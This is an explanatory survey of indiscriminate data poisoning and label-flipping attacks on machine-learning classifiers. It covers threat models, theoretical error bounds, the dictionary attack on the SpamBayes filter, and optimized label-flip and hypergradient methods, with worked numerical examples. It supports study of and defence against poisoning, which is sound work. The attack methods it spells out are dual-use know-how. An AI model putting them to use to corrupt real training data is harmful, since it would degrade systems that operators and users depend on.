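# Indiscriminate data poisoning and label flipping

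## What an indiscriminate poisoning attack is

Data poisoning is the corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. In an indiscriminate poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs in general. For example, a spam filter might discard legitimate mail, or an image classifier might confuse dogs with parrots. Researchers also call this an availability attack because it deprives legitimate users of a working system.

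The attack is possible because of how training works. A classifier, a model that assigns inputs to classes, has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example, which consists of features x (the words of an email, say) and a label y (the correct class). Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

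minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Nothing in this formula separates an honest example from a dishonest one. If an attacker supplies a share λ of the examples, training minimizes a different quantity:

(1 − λ) · (average loss on clean examples) + λ · (average loss on poisoned examples)

The resulting parameters are a compromise between the two terms. Even with a small λ, the influence can be large, because a single point with extreme feature values can shift the parameters as much as hundreds of ordinary points. Many learning methods assume that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*, and anyone who controls some of the training data can violate it.

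*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines an indiscriminate attack as one that aims to maximize the error on clean test samples. Two other forms of poisoning have different goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on test inputs chosen in advance, such as one competitor's emails. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. Both leave accuracy on other inputs mostly intact, which helps hide them. The distinction is less clear for language models, where an attacker can plant a trigger that makes the output useless for any prompt that contains it.

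The vocabulary comes from computer security, where Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. "Causative" attacks influence training, while "exploratory" ones only exploit an existing model. "Integrity" attacks let hostile inputs through, while "availability" attacks cause a denial of service, usually by making the system reject harmless inputs. The third axis runs from "targeted" to "indiscriminate", depending on how wide a class of inputs the attacker wants to affect. Later work on poisoning uses "availability" more loosely, for any general loss of accuracy.

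### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. In most work on indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker can add points to a clean training set. In some work, the attacker can overwrite existing points or, in an extreme variant, make small changes to all of them.

Two common measures of an attack's size are easy to confuse. The poisoning fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The share λ is the proportion of poison in the mixed set, so λ = ε/(1+ε). If an attacker adds 300 points to 10,000 clean ones, ε is 3% and λ is 300/10,300, or about 2.9%. The two are nearly equal at low rates, but when ε is 100%, λ is only 50%. If the attacker overwrites points instead of adding them, λ is the proportion overwritten.

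Attackers differ in how much they know. An attacker who knows only the data, or can collect similar data, can train a substitute model, design the poison against it and rely on the poison also harming the real one. An attacker who also knows the learner (the type of model and the training procedure) can calculate what each candidate point would do. The strongest attacker has the test data as well. Cinà and colleagues found that some published attacks need the test data to work as expected, and they warn that attacks designed around specific test samples should not be expected to generalize to others. An indiscriminate attack that uses the test set to choose its poison may therefore look stronger than it would be against new inputs.

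The permitted set contains the feature values and labels that a poisoned point may take. For example, pixels must lie within a fixed range, and a careful annotator may rule out absurd labels. The size of this set can matter as much as the number of poisoned points. In a simple model with two classes along a line, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) shows that the best attack always benefits from more poison. It also shows that a larger permitted set makes it easier to reverse the sign of the classifier's weight, because the attacker can place points with a larger loss.

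Finally, to measure the attack's effect, the experimenter trains a new model from scratch on the mixed data and compares its test error with that of a model trained on the clean data alone. The difference, in percentage points, is the error increase. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports accuracy drops this way. Retraining matters because many methods design poison for one particular set of parameters, and training from scratch may produce different ones.

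### How much damage is a lot

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when an adversary controls part of the data, so a measured increase in error is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. The standard goes back to Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first published as an extended abstract in 1988. In their model, each time the learning algorithm requests an example, it receives a clean one with probability 1 − λ and one chosen by an adversary with probability λ. The adversary can supply any example, has unlimited computing power, and knows both the true rule and the algorithm's internal state.

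Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below e unless λ is less than e/(1+e). In a simplified version of their argument, two candidate rules disagree about a single input, which makes up a proportion e of the clean data. The adversary uses its whole share λ of the data for copies of that input with the wrong label. The correct label then appears with frequency (1 − λ)e and the wrong one with frequency λ. These are equal when λ = e/(1+e), and the data then look exactly the same whichever rule is true. More examples or computing power cannot help, and any fixed answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Kearns and Li summarize the result by saying that 90 percent accuracy requires less than about 10 percent bad data.

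Rearranging the limit shows that a share λ of poison can force an error of λ/(1 − λ). Substituting λ = ε/(1+ε) reduces this to ε. The poisoning fraction ε is thus also the error that an attacker can force on the best possible learner in the worst case, with one clean point lost for each poisoned point. Researchers therefore usually check whether the error increase exceeds ε. An increase below ε means less than one error for each poisoned point, while an increase well above ε reveals a weakness in the particular learner. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) sets a higher standard, ideally an accuracy drop "far larger than ε".

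The threshold depends on what the learner and the attacker are allowed to do. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a learner allowed to randomize its predictions can halve the unavoidable error, to half of λ/(1 − λ). It also showed that fixed predictions can do about as well unless a single input makes up a large share of the data, as in the argument above. An attacker who chooses which clean points to overwrite can do more harm, because overwriting a point removes correct evidence as well as adding false evidence. The limit for fixed predictions is then 2λ. If one input makes up 2λ of the data, the attacker can balance its two labels by corrupting only half of its copies.

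These limits all describe the best possible learner, however slow. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples keeps the error proportional to the amount of corruption, but typically takes too much computation to run. Practical learners instead minimize a loss that is easier to optimize, so an attacker can push their error above ε.

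### The attack on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an early and unusually clear case, an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attack assumes an organization that trains one filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly. The attacker can send mail and controls the body of each message, but not its headers or its training label. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labeled as spam.

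SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter smooths the word scores, then combines those of the most informative words in a new message into a total between 0 and 1. It accepts messages with a total of up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure".

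The attack, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, consists of sending messages that contain as many words as possible. Word scores do not affect one another, and raising one can never lower a message's total, so adding a word can never weaken the attack. In an invented example with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam has a score of 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added, its score before smoothing is 505,000/607,020, or about 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages rises only from 0.02 to 0.18. Most of the damage therefore comes through less common words, such as names, jargon and misspellings, and ordinary mail is full of them.

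Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on a public collection of real email, with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They tested attacks using the 98,568 words of an English dictionary, the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, and a theoretically optimal list of every possible word. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training mail, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination.

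| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted | Marked as spam | Marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 83% | 12% |

The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. The attacker controlled few messages but most of the text, because the permitted set did not limit email length. A cap on length would have changed the result considerably. The experiment also used a 2008 filter that counts words independently, so its figures are weak evidence about models that learn in other ways.

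### Would anyone deploy the damaged model?

Testing a model before release can expose an indiscriminate attack. A developer who sees accuracy fall from 97% to 47% will not release the model, so the attack will only have wasted some computing time. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, accept this point for one setting, in which a customer pays an outside firm to train a model and then checks it on private test data. A model poisoned this way would fail the check. They give this as the main reason most such attacks assume that the victim trains the model and the attacker has access only to the data.

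The objection is strong when the defender holds trusted data, and the defender can then do more than test the final model once. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects any message that does too much harm. It caught every dictionary-attack message in their first trials and in the larger trials of Barreno and colleagues, but there it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail and increased training time a hundredfold.

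The objection is much weaker when the test data come from the same source as the training data. According to Cinà and colleagues, users normally collect data, sometimes from the internet, and then split them into a training set and a test set. If the poison entered before the split, the test set contains it too, and a model that has learned the attacker's false pattern scores well for reproducing it. Blanc and colleagues identify a related problem in theory. When an adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing what to corrupt, the held-out data may not be independent of the models they are used to evaluate. A developer training on a new task may also have no earlier clean result to compare with, and so might attribute 85% accuracy to the natural difficulty of the task.

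Continual retraining gives attackers a different opportunity, because a filter that retrains every week has to accept new data quickly and its accuracy will vary as people's mail changes. An attacker can also add poison gradually. Suppose a filter has a 3% error rate and its operator tests it each week on 1,000 fresh messages. Chance alone moves the measured error by about half a percentage point either way. Poison that adds 0.2 points a week would be hard to notice from one week to the next, but it would add more than 5 points in six months. The operator would probably miss it if they compared each version only with the previous one, but would have a good chance of catching it if they kept an old model and a fixed, trusted test set.

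Detecting the attack may not defeat the attacker. In Nelson and colleagues' scenario, a spammer wants the victim to give up on the filter, since a user who switches it off will see the spam. The same holds for any attacker who wants a system taken out of use. If the poisoned model fails a validation test, such an attacker still does part of the intended harm unless the operator has a clean older model to fall back on.

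## Flipping training labels, at random and by design

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels of existing training examples and leaves their features as they are. Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, it doesn't require the attacker to write any messages. Anyone who supplies labels can attempt it. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) gives the example of collaborative spam filtering, where an attacker with an ordinary account can report spam as legitimate mail.

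Annotators also mislabel data by accident. Theorists have long studied how many random label errors a learner can tolerate, and some of their results are reassuring. Those results do not apply when an attacker chooses which labels to change.

### Ten points and two flips

A very small dataset is enough to show the difference. Put four points at x = 1 and one at x = 6, all labelled +1, and add their mirror images at −1 and −6, labelled −1. Fit the line y = wx by least squares, and predict the sign of wx for each input. The fitted weight is

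w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

On the clean data, the weight is 20/80. Because it is positive, the classifier gets every point right. Flipping a label doesn't change the denominator, but it reduces the numerator by twice the point's distance, which is 2 for a near point and 12 for a distant one. There are 45 ways to choose two labels to flip.

| Flipped points | Number of pairs | w | Accuracy on clean labels |
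|---|---|---|---|
| Both at distance 1 | 28 | 16/80 | 100% |
| One at each distance | 16 | 6/80 | 100% |
| Both at distance 6 | 1 | −4/80 | 0% |

Flipping two labels at random has a 1 in 45 chance (about 2%) of doing any harm, but an attacker who chooses which two to flip can reverse every prediction. The number of flips is a poor guide to the damage here, since flipping the labels of all eight near points, 80% of the data, would still leave w at 4/80 and accuracy at 100%.

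The effect of the flips also depends on the loss function. A learner that chose w to minimize the number of mistakes on the training labels would keep a positive w after any two flips, because a positive w contradicts two labels and a negative w contradicts eight. The chosen pair succeeds only because least squares gives distant points more influence.

### Why random flips leave the best classifier in place

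Counting mistakes in this way amounts to using the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose that chance flips each label independently with the same probability η. A classifier with true error R then disagrees with the noisy label in two cases: it is right and the label is flipped, or it is wrong and the label is intact. Its error on the noisy labels is therefore

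η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, use this identity to prove that the classifier with the lowest error on clean labels also has the lowest error on noisy ones, provided η is below 1/2. With η at 20%, for example, a classifier with 5% true error has 23% error on the noisy labels, and one with 10% true error has 26%, so their order is the same. At η = 1/2 the factor 1 − 2η is zero and every classifier has 50% error on the noisy labels, and above 1/2 the order reverses.

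The theorem concerns expected error, which in effect assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a learner needs more data to compensate for random noise. In the example, noise narrows the gap between the two classifiers from 5 points to 3, which makes them harder to tell apart.

The result also depends on the noise being uniform. If the noise rate varies from point to point but stays below one half, the best classifier is guaranteed to remain the best only if it makes no mistakes on the clean labels. Manwani and Sastry give a counterexample with 16 points whose true boundary is a curve, while the learner can draw only straight lines. The best line misclassifies two points. With 12.5% noise on one of those two and 40% noise on three others, a line that misclassifies four points scores better on the noisy labels. Noise that varies between points can therefore mislead a learner that tolerates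 uniform noise, even when the flips are random rather than fixed in advance.

### Where convex losses fail

Most learning algorithms used in practice replace the 0–1 loss with a convex one, so that a descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. But a convex loss penalizes a misclassified point more the farther it lies from the decision boundary, with no upper limit. One flipped label far from the boundary can therefore outweigh several correct labels close to it.

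Least squares copes well with even noise. Its best weights are the product of a term that depends only on the features and the average of x times y. Random flips don't change the features, but they multiply that average by 1 − 2η. Manwani and Sastry show that every weight therefore shrinks by the same factor, so no prediction changes sign. In the ten-point example, the average of w over all 45 pairs is 12/80, exactly 60% of the clean value. Uneven noise removes this protection too. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points around a circle and gave twelve of them a 40% chance of a wrong label, which tilted the fitted line enough to misclassify four.

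Other convex losses can fail even under uniform noise. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a wide margin between two classes, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the model's output before it takes the sign. Logistic regression uses the log loss, and AdaBoost, described below, uses the exponential loss. Manwani and Sastry tested all three losses on three points, x = 5 and x = 10 with label −1 and x = 11 with label +1. On clean labels, each loss puts the threshold between 10 and 11. With 30% noise, the threshold falls to 8.0 for the hinge loss, 9.9 for the log loss and 8.3 for the exponential loss, so each misclassifies x = 10. Least squares puts the threshold at about 10.1 with or without noise.

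The example is weaker evidence against logistic regression than it seems. For the log and exponential losses, Manwani and Sastry fixed the slope at 1 and let the learner change only the threshold, so the model could not respond to noisy labels by becoming less confident. If logistic regression can also choose its slope, its threshold under the same noise is about 10.2, and it classifies all three points correctly. The hinge-loss version still failed, even though its slope could vary.

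Long and Servedio proved a much more general result in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009). Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones, and AdaBoost is its best-known form. Their theorem covers every convex, smooth loss that never rises as the margin y·f(x) grows and falls towards zero for large margins. For any such loss and any noise rate between zero and one half, they construct four examples that a linear rule can classify perfectly, but the learner misclassifies half of them after training with label noise at that rate.

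All four examples have the label +1. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A weight vector pointing along the first axis classifies all of them correctly. Under noise, however, the example at (1, 0) sometimes appears with the label −1, and the vector then incurs a large loss because it confidently predicts +1. The learner can reduce this loss by turning the vector away from the first axis. The example at (γ, 5γ) affects the direction of the turn more than the two at (γ, −γ) combined, so the vector turns upward, far enough to misclassify both of those examples. Stopping the training early or limiting the total size of the weights does not prevent these errors.

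Long and Servedio pick γ after they know the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem shows that each loss has a bad dataset. It doesn't show that noise ruins ordinary datasets. They leave open whether boosters can tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ. In an experiment with a related construction and 10% noise, the average training error over 100 datasets was 33% for AdaBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler loss.

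*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes the failure to the linear model rather than to convex losses. It presents a boosting algorithm that also minimizes convex losses but can build decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails with linear models but learns the best possible predictor with the others, at any noise rate. The two papers are largely compatible on the mathematics. Long and Servedio had already noted that a learner free to use any function could make all its predictions with equally low confidence, so that every error would add the same loss. A linear model cannot do this, because its confidence has to grow with distance from the boundary. The failure comes from combining a convex loss with a restricted model, which fits the logistic regression example above.

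Another option is to change the loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses tolerate uniform label noise, but they are non-convex and so harder to minimize. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − y·f(x), is convex and also tolerates uniform noise. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) point out that tolerance here means only that noise makes the classifier no worse. They give a dataset that a linear rule can separate perfectly, but on which minimizing the unhinged loss produces a classifier that gets half the examples wrong even without noise.

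On real data the effects are milder than in these constructions. Manwani and Sastry trained four linear learners on the Iris dataset of flower measurements to separate one species from the other two. They averaged the results over ten noisy copies of the data and tested on the same flowers with their original labels. The learner in the first column uses a slow random search to approximately minimize the 0–1 loss.

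| Label noise | 0–1 loss | SVM (hinge) | Least squares | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| Even, 10% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Even, 20% | 97.1% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Even, 30% | 97.1% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Uneven, 15–30% | 97.0% | 82.5% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

The last row comes from the worse of two uneven patterns, in which the chance of a flip depended on the flower's first two measurements. Least squares and logistic regression both did worse under it than under uniform noise at 30%, although no region had a flip rate above 30%. The SVM column probably makes the hinge loss look weaker than it is, because Manwani and Sastry set the SVM's penalty on training errors very high, at C = 1,000, which pushes it to fit wrong labels as well as right ones.

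### Searching for the worst flips

An attacker wants the most harmful unevenness possible. Xiao and colleagues state the problem for a training set with labels y₁, …, yₙ and a budget of L flips:

maximize over z: the error of the model trained on (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ)

subject to: at most L of the labels zᵢ differ from yᵢ

This problem is bilevel, because the attacker must train a model before scoring any choice of labels, and it is also combinatorial. With 200 examples and 20 flips, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets, and each needs its own training run. The attacker can't score each flip separately and take the top L, because flips interact. In the ten-point example, errors appear only when both distant labels are flipped. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so all practical attacks use approximations.

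Most of these attacks replace the error count with a smoother measure, such as the retrained model's loss on the clean labels, which can change before any errors appear. With the ten points, an attacker who counts errors has no reason to prefer any first flip. Flipping one distant label leaves the number of errors at zero, but it cuts w from 20/80 to 8/80, which raises the loss far more than flipping a near one does. An attacker who follows the loss therefore flips one distant label and then the other.

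Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support vector machines under adversarial label noise*, generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that did the most damage. Their method favours points that the clean SVM classifies confidently. Those points have no influence on the clean solution, but once their labels change they become serious errors, and the boundary moves towards them. To coordinate the flips, the method also draws a random boundary and favours positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, so that the flips all turn the real boundary the same way. Xiao and colleagues revised this attack to select the candidate set that tilts the SVM's boundary furthest from its clean position.

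Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial label flips attack on support vector machines*, introduced an attack called ALFA. It searches for false labels that the original classifier fits badly and a new classifier fits well. The algorithm includes every example twice, once with each label, and gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two copies. It then alternates between two easier problems:

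- With the weights fixed, it trains an SVM on the doubled data.
- With the SVM fixed, it shifts weight towards the false labels that best serve the objective, within the budget of L.

When the process converges, ALFA flips the L labels with the most weight on their false copies. Splitting the weights avoids a search over whole sets of labels, but the result may not be optimal because of the final rounding.

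Xiao and colleagues added two more attacks. One lets the labels take any real value within a range and uses calculus to find how the SVM's solution responds to a small change in each. The calculation assumes the change is too small to move any training point onto or off the margin, so the attack updates the SVM after every step. It converts the largest changes into actual flips, one at a time, until the budget runs out. The other attack, correlated clusters, starts with single flips chosen at random and grows them into sets. It retrains the SVM to measure each proposed change and discards the weakest sets. This attack comes closest to solving the original problem directly, but takes much more computing time.

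All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the learner and the full training set. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao et al., 2017) relaxes the assumption about the learner by designing the flips on a substitute linear model. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice et al., 2018) uses a simpler greedy search, which repeatedly flips whichever remaining label appears to do the most damage when flipped.

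### What chosen flips do to support vector machines

Xiao and colleagues compared their four attacks with three simple baselines: flipping the labels of random points, of those nearest the boundary, and of those farthest from it. They tested SVMs with two kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A linear kernel gives a straight boundary, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel lets the boundary curve because each training point's influence fades with distance.

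Xiao and colleagues began with two-dimensional artificial data, using 200 training points, 20 flips and 800 test points. On data with a parabolic boundary, correlated clusters raised the RBF machine's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore added 19.25 points of error, close to the worst-case limit of 2λ for overwritten data, which is 20 points here. The chosen flips generally did more harm than random ones, even though they used the most damaging of ten random sets as the baseline.

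They then took 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five public datasets, with between 23 and 124 features. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to close to 50% on most of the datasets, about as bad as guessing between two classes. The three baselines barely reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall, and raised the RBF machine's error to almost 50% on two of the datasets. ALFA and the tilting attack matched it on two others with far less computation.

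The baseline of flipping the farthest points worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones. The ten-point example suggests that this is because a distant point can shift the whole boundary in a linear model but mostly affects its own neighbourhood in an RBF model. This does not make the RBF kernel safer, and Xiao and colleagues found that a flexible boundary can even be easier to distort with well-chosen flips. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit the effect of extreme feature values, but label flipping doesn't require extreme values.

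These experiments measure close to a worst case. The attacker saw all the training data and knew the learner, the training sets were small, and every flip counted equally toward the attacker's limit. In practice, a reviewer is more likely to notice a false label on an obvious example, and the tilting attack tends to flip confidently classified examples. Xiao and colleagues left attackers with limited knowledge and unequally weighted flips to future work.

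### Random flips in a 2026 comparison

Many evaluations still use random flips because they take only a few lines of code. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares three classical models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. The third model, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. Khan and Abusaqer trained on 8,000 images, tested on 2,000, and gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. The last three columns give the error increase in percentage points.

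| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

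The linear models clearly suffered more than the forest, but with one marginal exception, every increase in error was smaller than the percentage of labels flipped. The smaller differences mean little, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and, with 2,000 test images, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of 85% by about 0.8 points either way. None of the forest's losses was larger than that, and chance may also explain why the forest appears to do better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

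Random flips also do less harm with ten classes than with two. If 20% of a digit's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong class receives only about 2% of that digit's examples, while the right class keeps 80%. An attacker who flipped the same 20% to a single wrong class would create a much stronger false signal.

The comparison suggests only that, on these datasets, a random forest handles scattered labelling mistakes better than two linear models do. It cannot establish how any of the three would fare against an attacker, because the labels were flipped at random. Khan and Abusaqer caution that the result does not make random forests robust to poisoning in general. A fair test would give the attacker the same number of flips and let them search for the most damaging ones against each model.

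## Poisoning as a bilevel problem, and its first solution on support vector machines

An attacker who flips labels chooses from a finite list of options. An attacker who adds new points can also choose their features, and these often vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel. Continuous features allow infinitely many candidate points, but they also let the attacker use calculus to find which way to move a point to make it more harmful.

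The problem has two levels, like the search for the worst label flips:

maximize over P: V(θ*), the trained model's loss on clean validation data

subject to: θ* minimizes F(θ, P), the training loss on the clean data plus P

Here P is the set of poisoned points, each of which must lie in the permitted set. As in most label-flip attacks, the attacker maximizes a loss rather than a count of errors. The validation data are separate from the training data because the attacker wants errors on new inputs.

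*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best response. The attacker is the leader and fixes P, then the learner trains on it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still presents indiscriminate poisoning as a bilevel problem and adapts it to targeted attacks by changing the outer maximization to a minimization.

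### The hypergradient

Gradient ascent takes many small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest. V is computed from the trained parameters and the clean validation data, so a poisoned point can affect V only by changing the parameters that training produces. If the attacker holds those parameters fixed, the gradient of V with respect to the poisoned point is zero, and gradient ascent leaves the point where it is.

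The attacker therefore needs the hypergradient, which includes this indirect effect. For a single poisoned point x, the chain rule gives

dV/dx = (dV/dθ*) · (dθ*/dx)

The first factor is the ordinary gradient of the validation loss. The second is how the trained parameters would change if the point moved slightly and the learner were retrained. An attacker could estimate it by changing one feature at a time and retraining, but a 28 × 28 pixel image would need 784 training runs for every step.

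The implicit function theorem gives the same information from one trained model. At the minimum of the training loss, its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. After x moves and the learner retrains, the gradient must be zero again, so its total rate of change is zero:

H · (dθ*/dx) + B = 0, and therefore dθ*/dx = −H⁻¹B

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. B is the rate at which moving x changes the training gradient while the parameters stay fixed. The gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so moving x makes it nonzero, and the parameters shift until it is zero again. For a given change in the gradient, they shift farthest in directions where the training loss has little curvature.

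The derivation needs a smooth training loss, since otherwise H may not exist, and a unique minimum, because the attacker must know which solution training will reach. H must also be invertible. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the data do not determine the parameters in that direction and the equation has no unique solution. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three conditions.

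Deep networks generally do not have a unique minimum. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) still uses the formula on them, but restarts the network from new random parameters every few steps so that the poison does not become specific to one minimum. The formula also requires inverting H, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) calls direct inversion impractical even for problems of moderate size. Because the formula assumes that training has reached the minimum, each hypergradient also requires a full training run, as *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) points out. Attacks on larger models therefore approximate the hypergradient.

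Even a correct hypergradient gives only the local slope of the attacker's objective. The bilevel problem is generally non-convex, even when the learner's own problem is convex, so an attacker who follows the hypergradient uphill may stop at an attack that does far less damage than the most harmful one.

### Adding one point to the ten-point dataset

The ten-point dataset from the previous section is simple enough to check all of this by hand. Its clean least-squares weight is w = 20/80. Adding one point at x with the label −1 changes the weight to

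w = (20 − x) / (80 + x²)

If the training loss is half the sum of squared errors, then H = 80 + x² and B = 2wx + 1. At x = 1, H is 81, the weight w is 19/81 (about 0.235), and B is about 1.469. The formula gives dw/dx = −1.469/81 = −0.0181, and differentiating the expression for w directly gives the same answer.

To find which way to move the point, the attacker also needs the slope of V with respect to w. Suppose the validation data are the ten clean points, and V is half the sum of their squared errors. Then dV/dw = 80w − 20, which is about −1.23 here. The hypergradient is (−1.23) × (−0.0181), or about +0.022, so the attacker moves the point outward.

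The slope is reliable only for short moves. Between x = 1 and x = 1.1, it predicts that w falls by 0.00181, and w actually falls by 0.00184. Extended to x = 6, it predicts a weight of 0.144, while retraining gives 0.121. Such attacks therefore retrain the model and recalculate the hypergradient after each step.

When the point moves past x = 20, w becomes negative and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. w is lowest near x = 41.9, at about −0.012. Beyond that it stays negative but rises towards zero, because x² in the denominator grows faster than x in the numerator.

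One poisoned point, at ε = 10%, has thus turned a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong. But the clean data all lie between −6 and 6, so a check on feature values would reject a point beyond 20. If x may not exceed 6, the attacker needs four points at 6. Each subtracts 6 from the numerator, so three leave it at 2 and the fourth takes it to −4. The number of points needed depends on the limit on x.

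| Largest permitted x | Points needed | Poisoning fraction ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 210% |
| 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 25 | 1 | 10% |

The number of poison points the attacker needs therefore depends on the permitted set. With a limit of 1, the poison has to outnumber the clean data by more than two to one, and an attacker with that much control hardly needs an optimizer. Flipping also takes fewer points than adding here, since two flips at distance 6 have the same effect as four added points.

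The result also depends on the starting point. If the attacker instead starts at x = −1, still with the label −1, the poison point is a copy of a clean one and raises w slightly above its clean value. The validation loss rises a little because any departure from the best-fitting weight increases it. Gradient ascent increases the loss further until it stops near x = −1.9, where w is 0.262 and the classifier still classifies every clean point correctly. If the attacker starts at x = 0, the hypergradient is zero and the point does not move.

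### Charging the attacker for changes

A limit on feature values is one way to restrict an attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put a cost on every change instead. Their attacker starts from a dataset D₀ and looks for an altered version D that minimizes

R(θ*) + E(D, D₀)

where θ* is the model that the learner trains on D. The risk R measures how far this model is from what the attacker wants, and the effort E measures how much the attacker changed the data. Setting R to minus the validation loss turns this into an indiscriminate attack.

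The formulation comes from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015) defines in *Machine Teaching* as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Just as a teacher who knows how a student learns can design a lesson that leads to the right model, an attacker who knows the learning algorithm can design training data that leads to a harmful one.

Mei and Zhu's main contribution was a general method for any learner with a convex and well-behaved objective. They replace the inner problem with the conditions that hold at its solution, then use the implicit function theorem to calculate the gradient. Each round takes one gradient step on the data, moves any forbidden values back into the permitted set and retrains the model. They worked out the details for SVMs, logistic regression and least squares. The method requires data that can change continuously,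 so it does not cover label flips.

Their experiments steered learners towards particular models and did not measure a general loss of accuracy. In one, the attacker wanted a logistic-regression spam filter, trained on 4,601 emails, to ignore the word "credit". Setting the word's frequency to zero in every email achieved this with an effort of 390, while the optimized attack needed 232.

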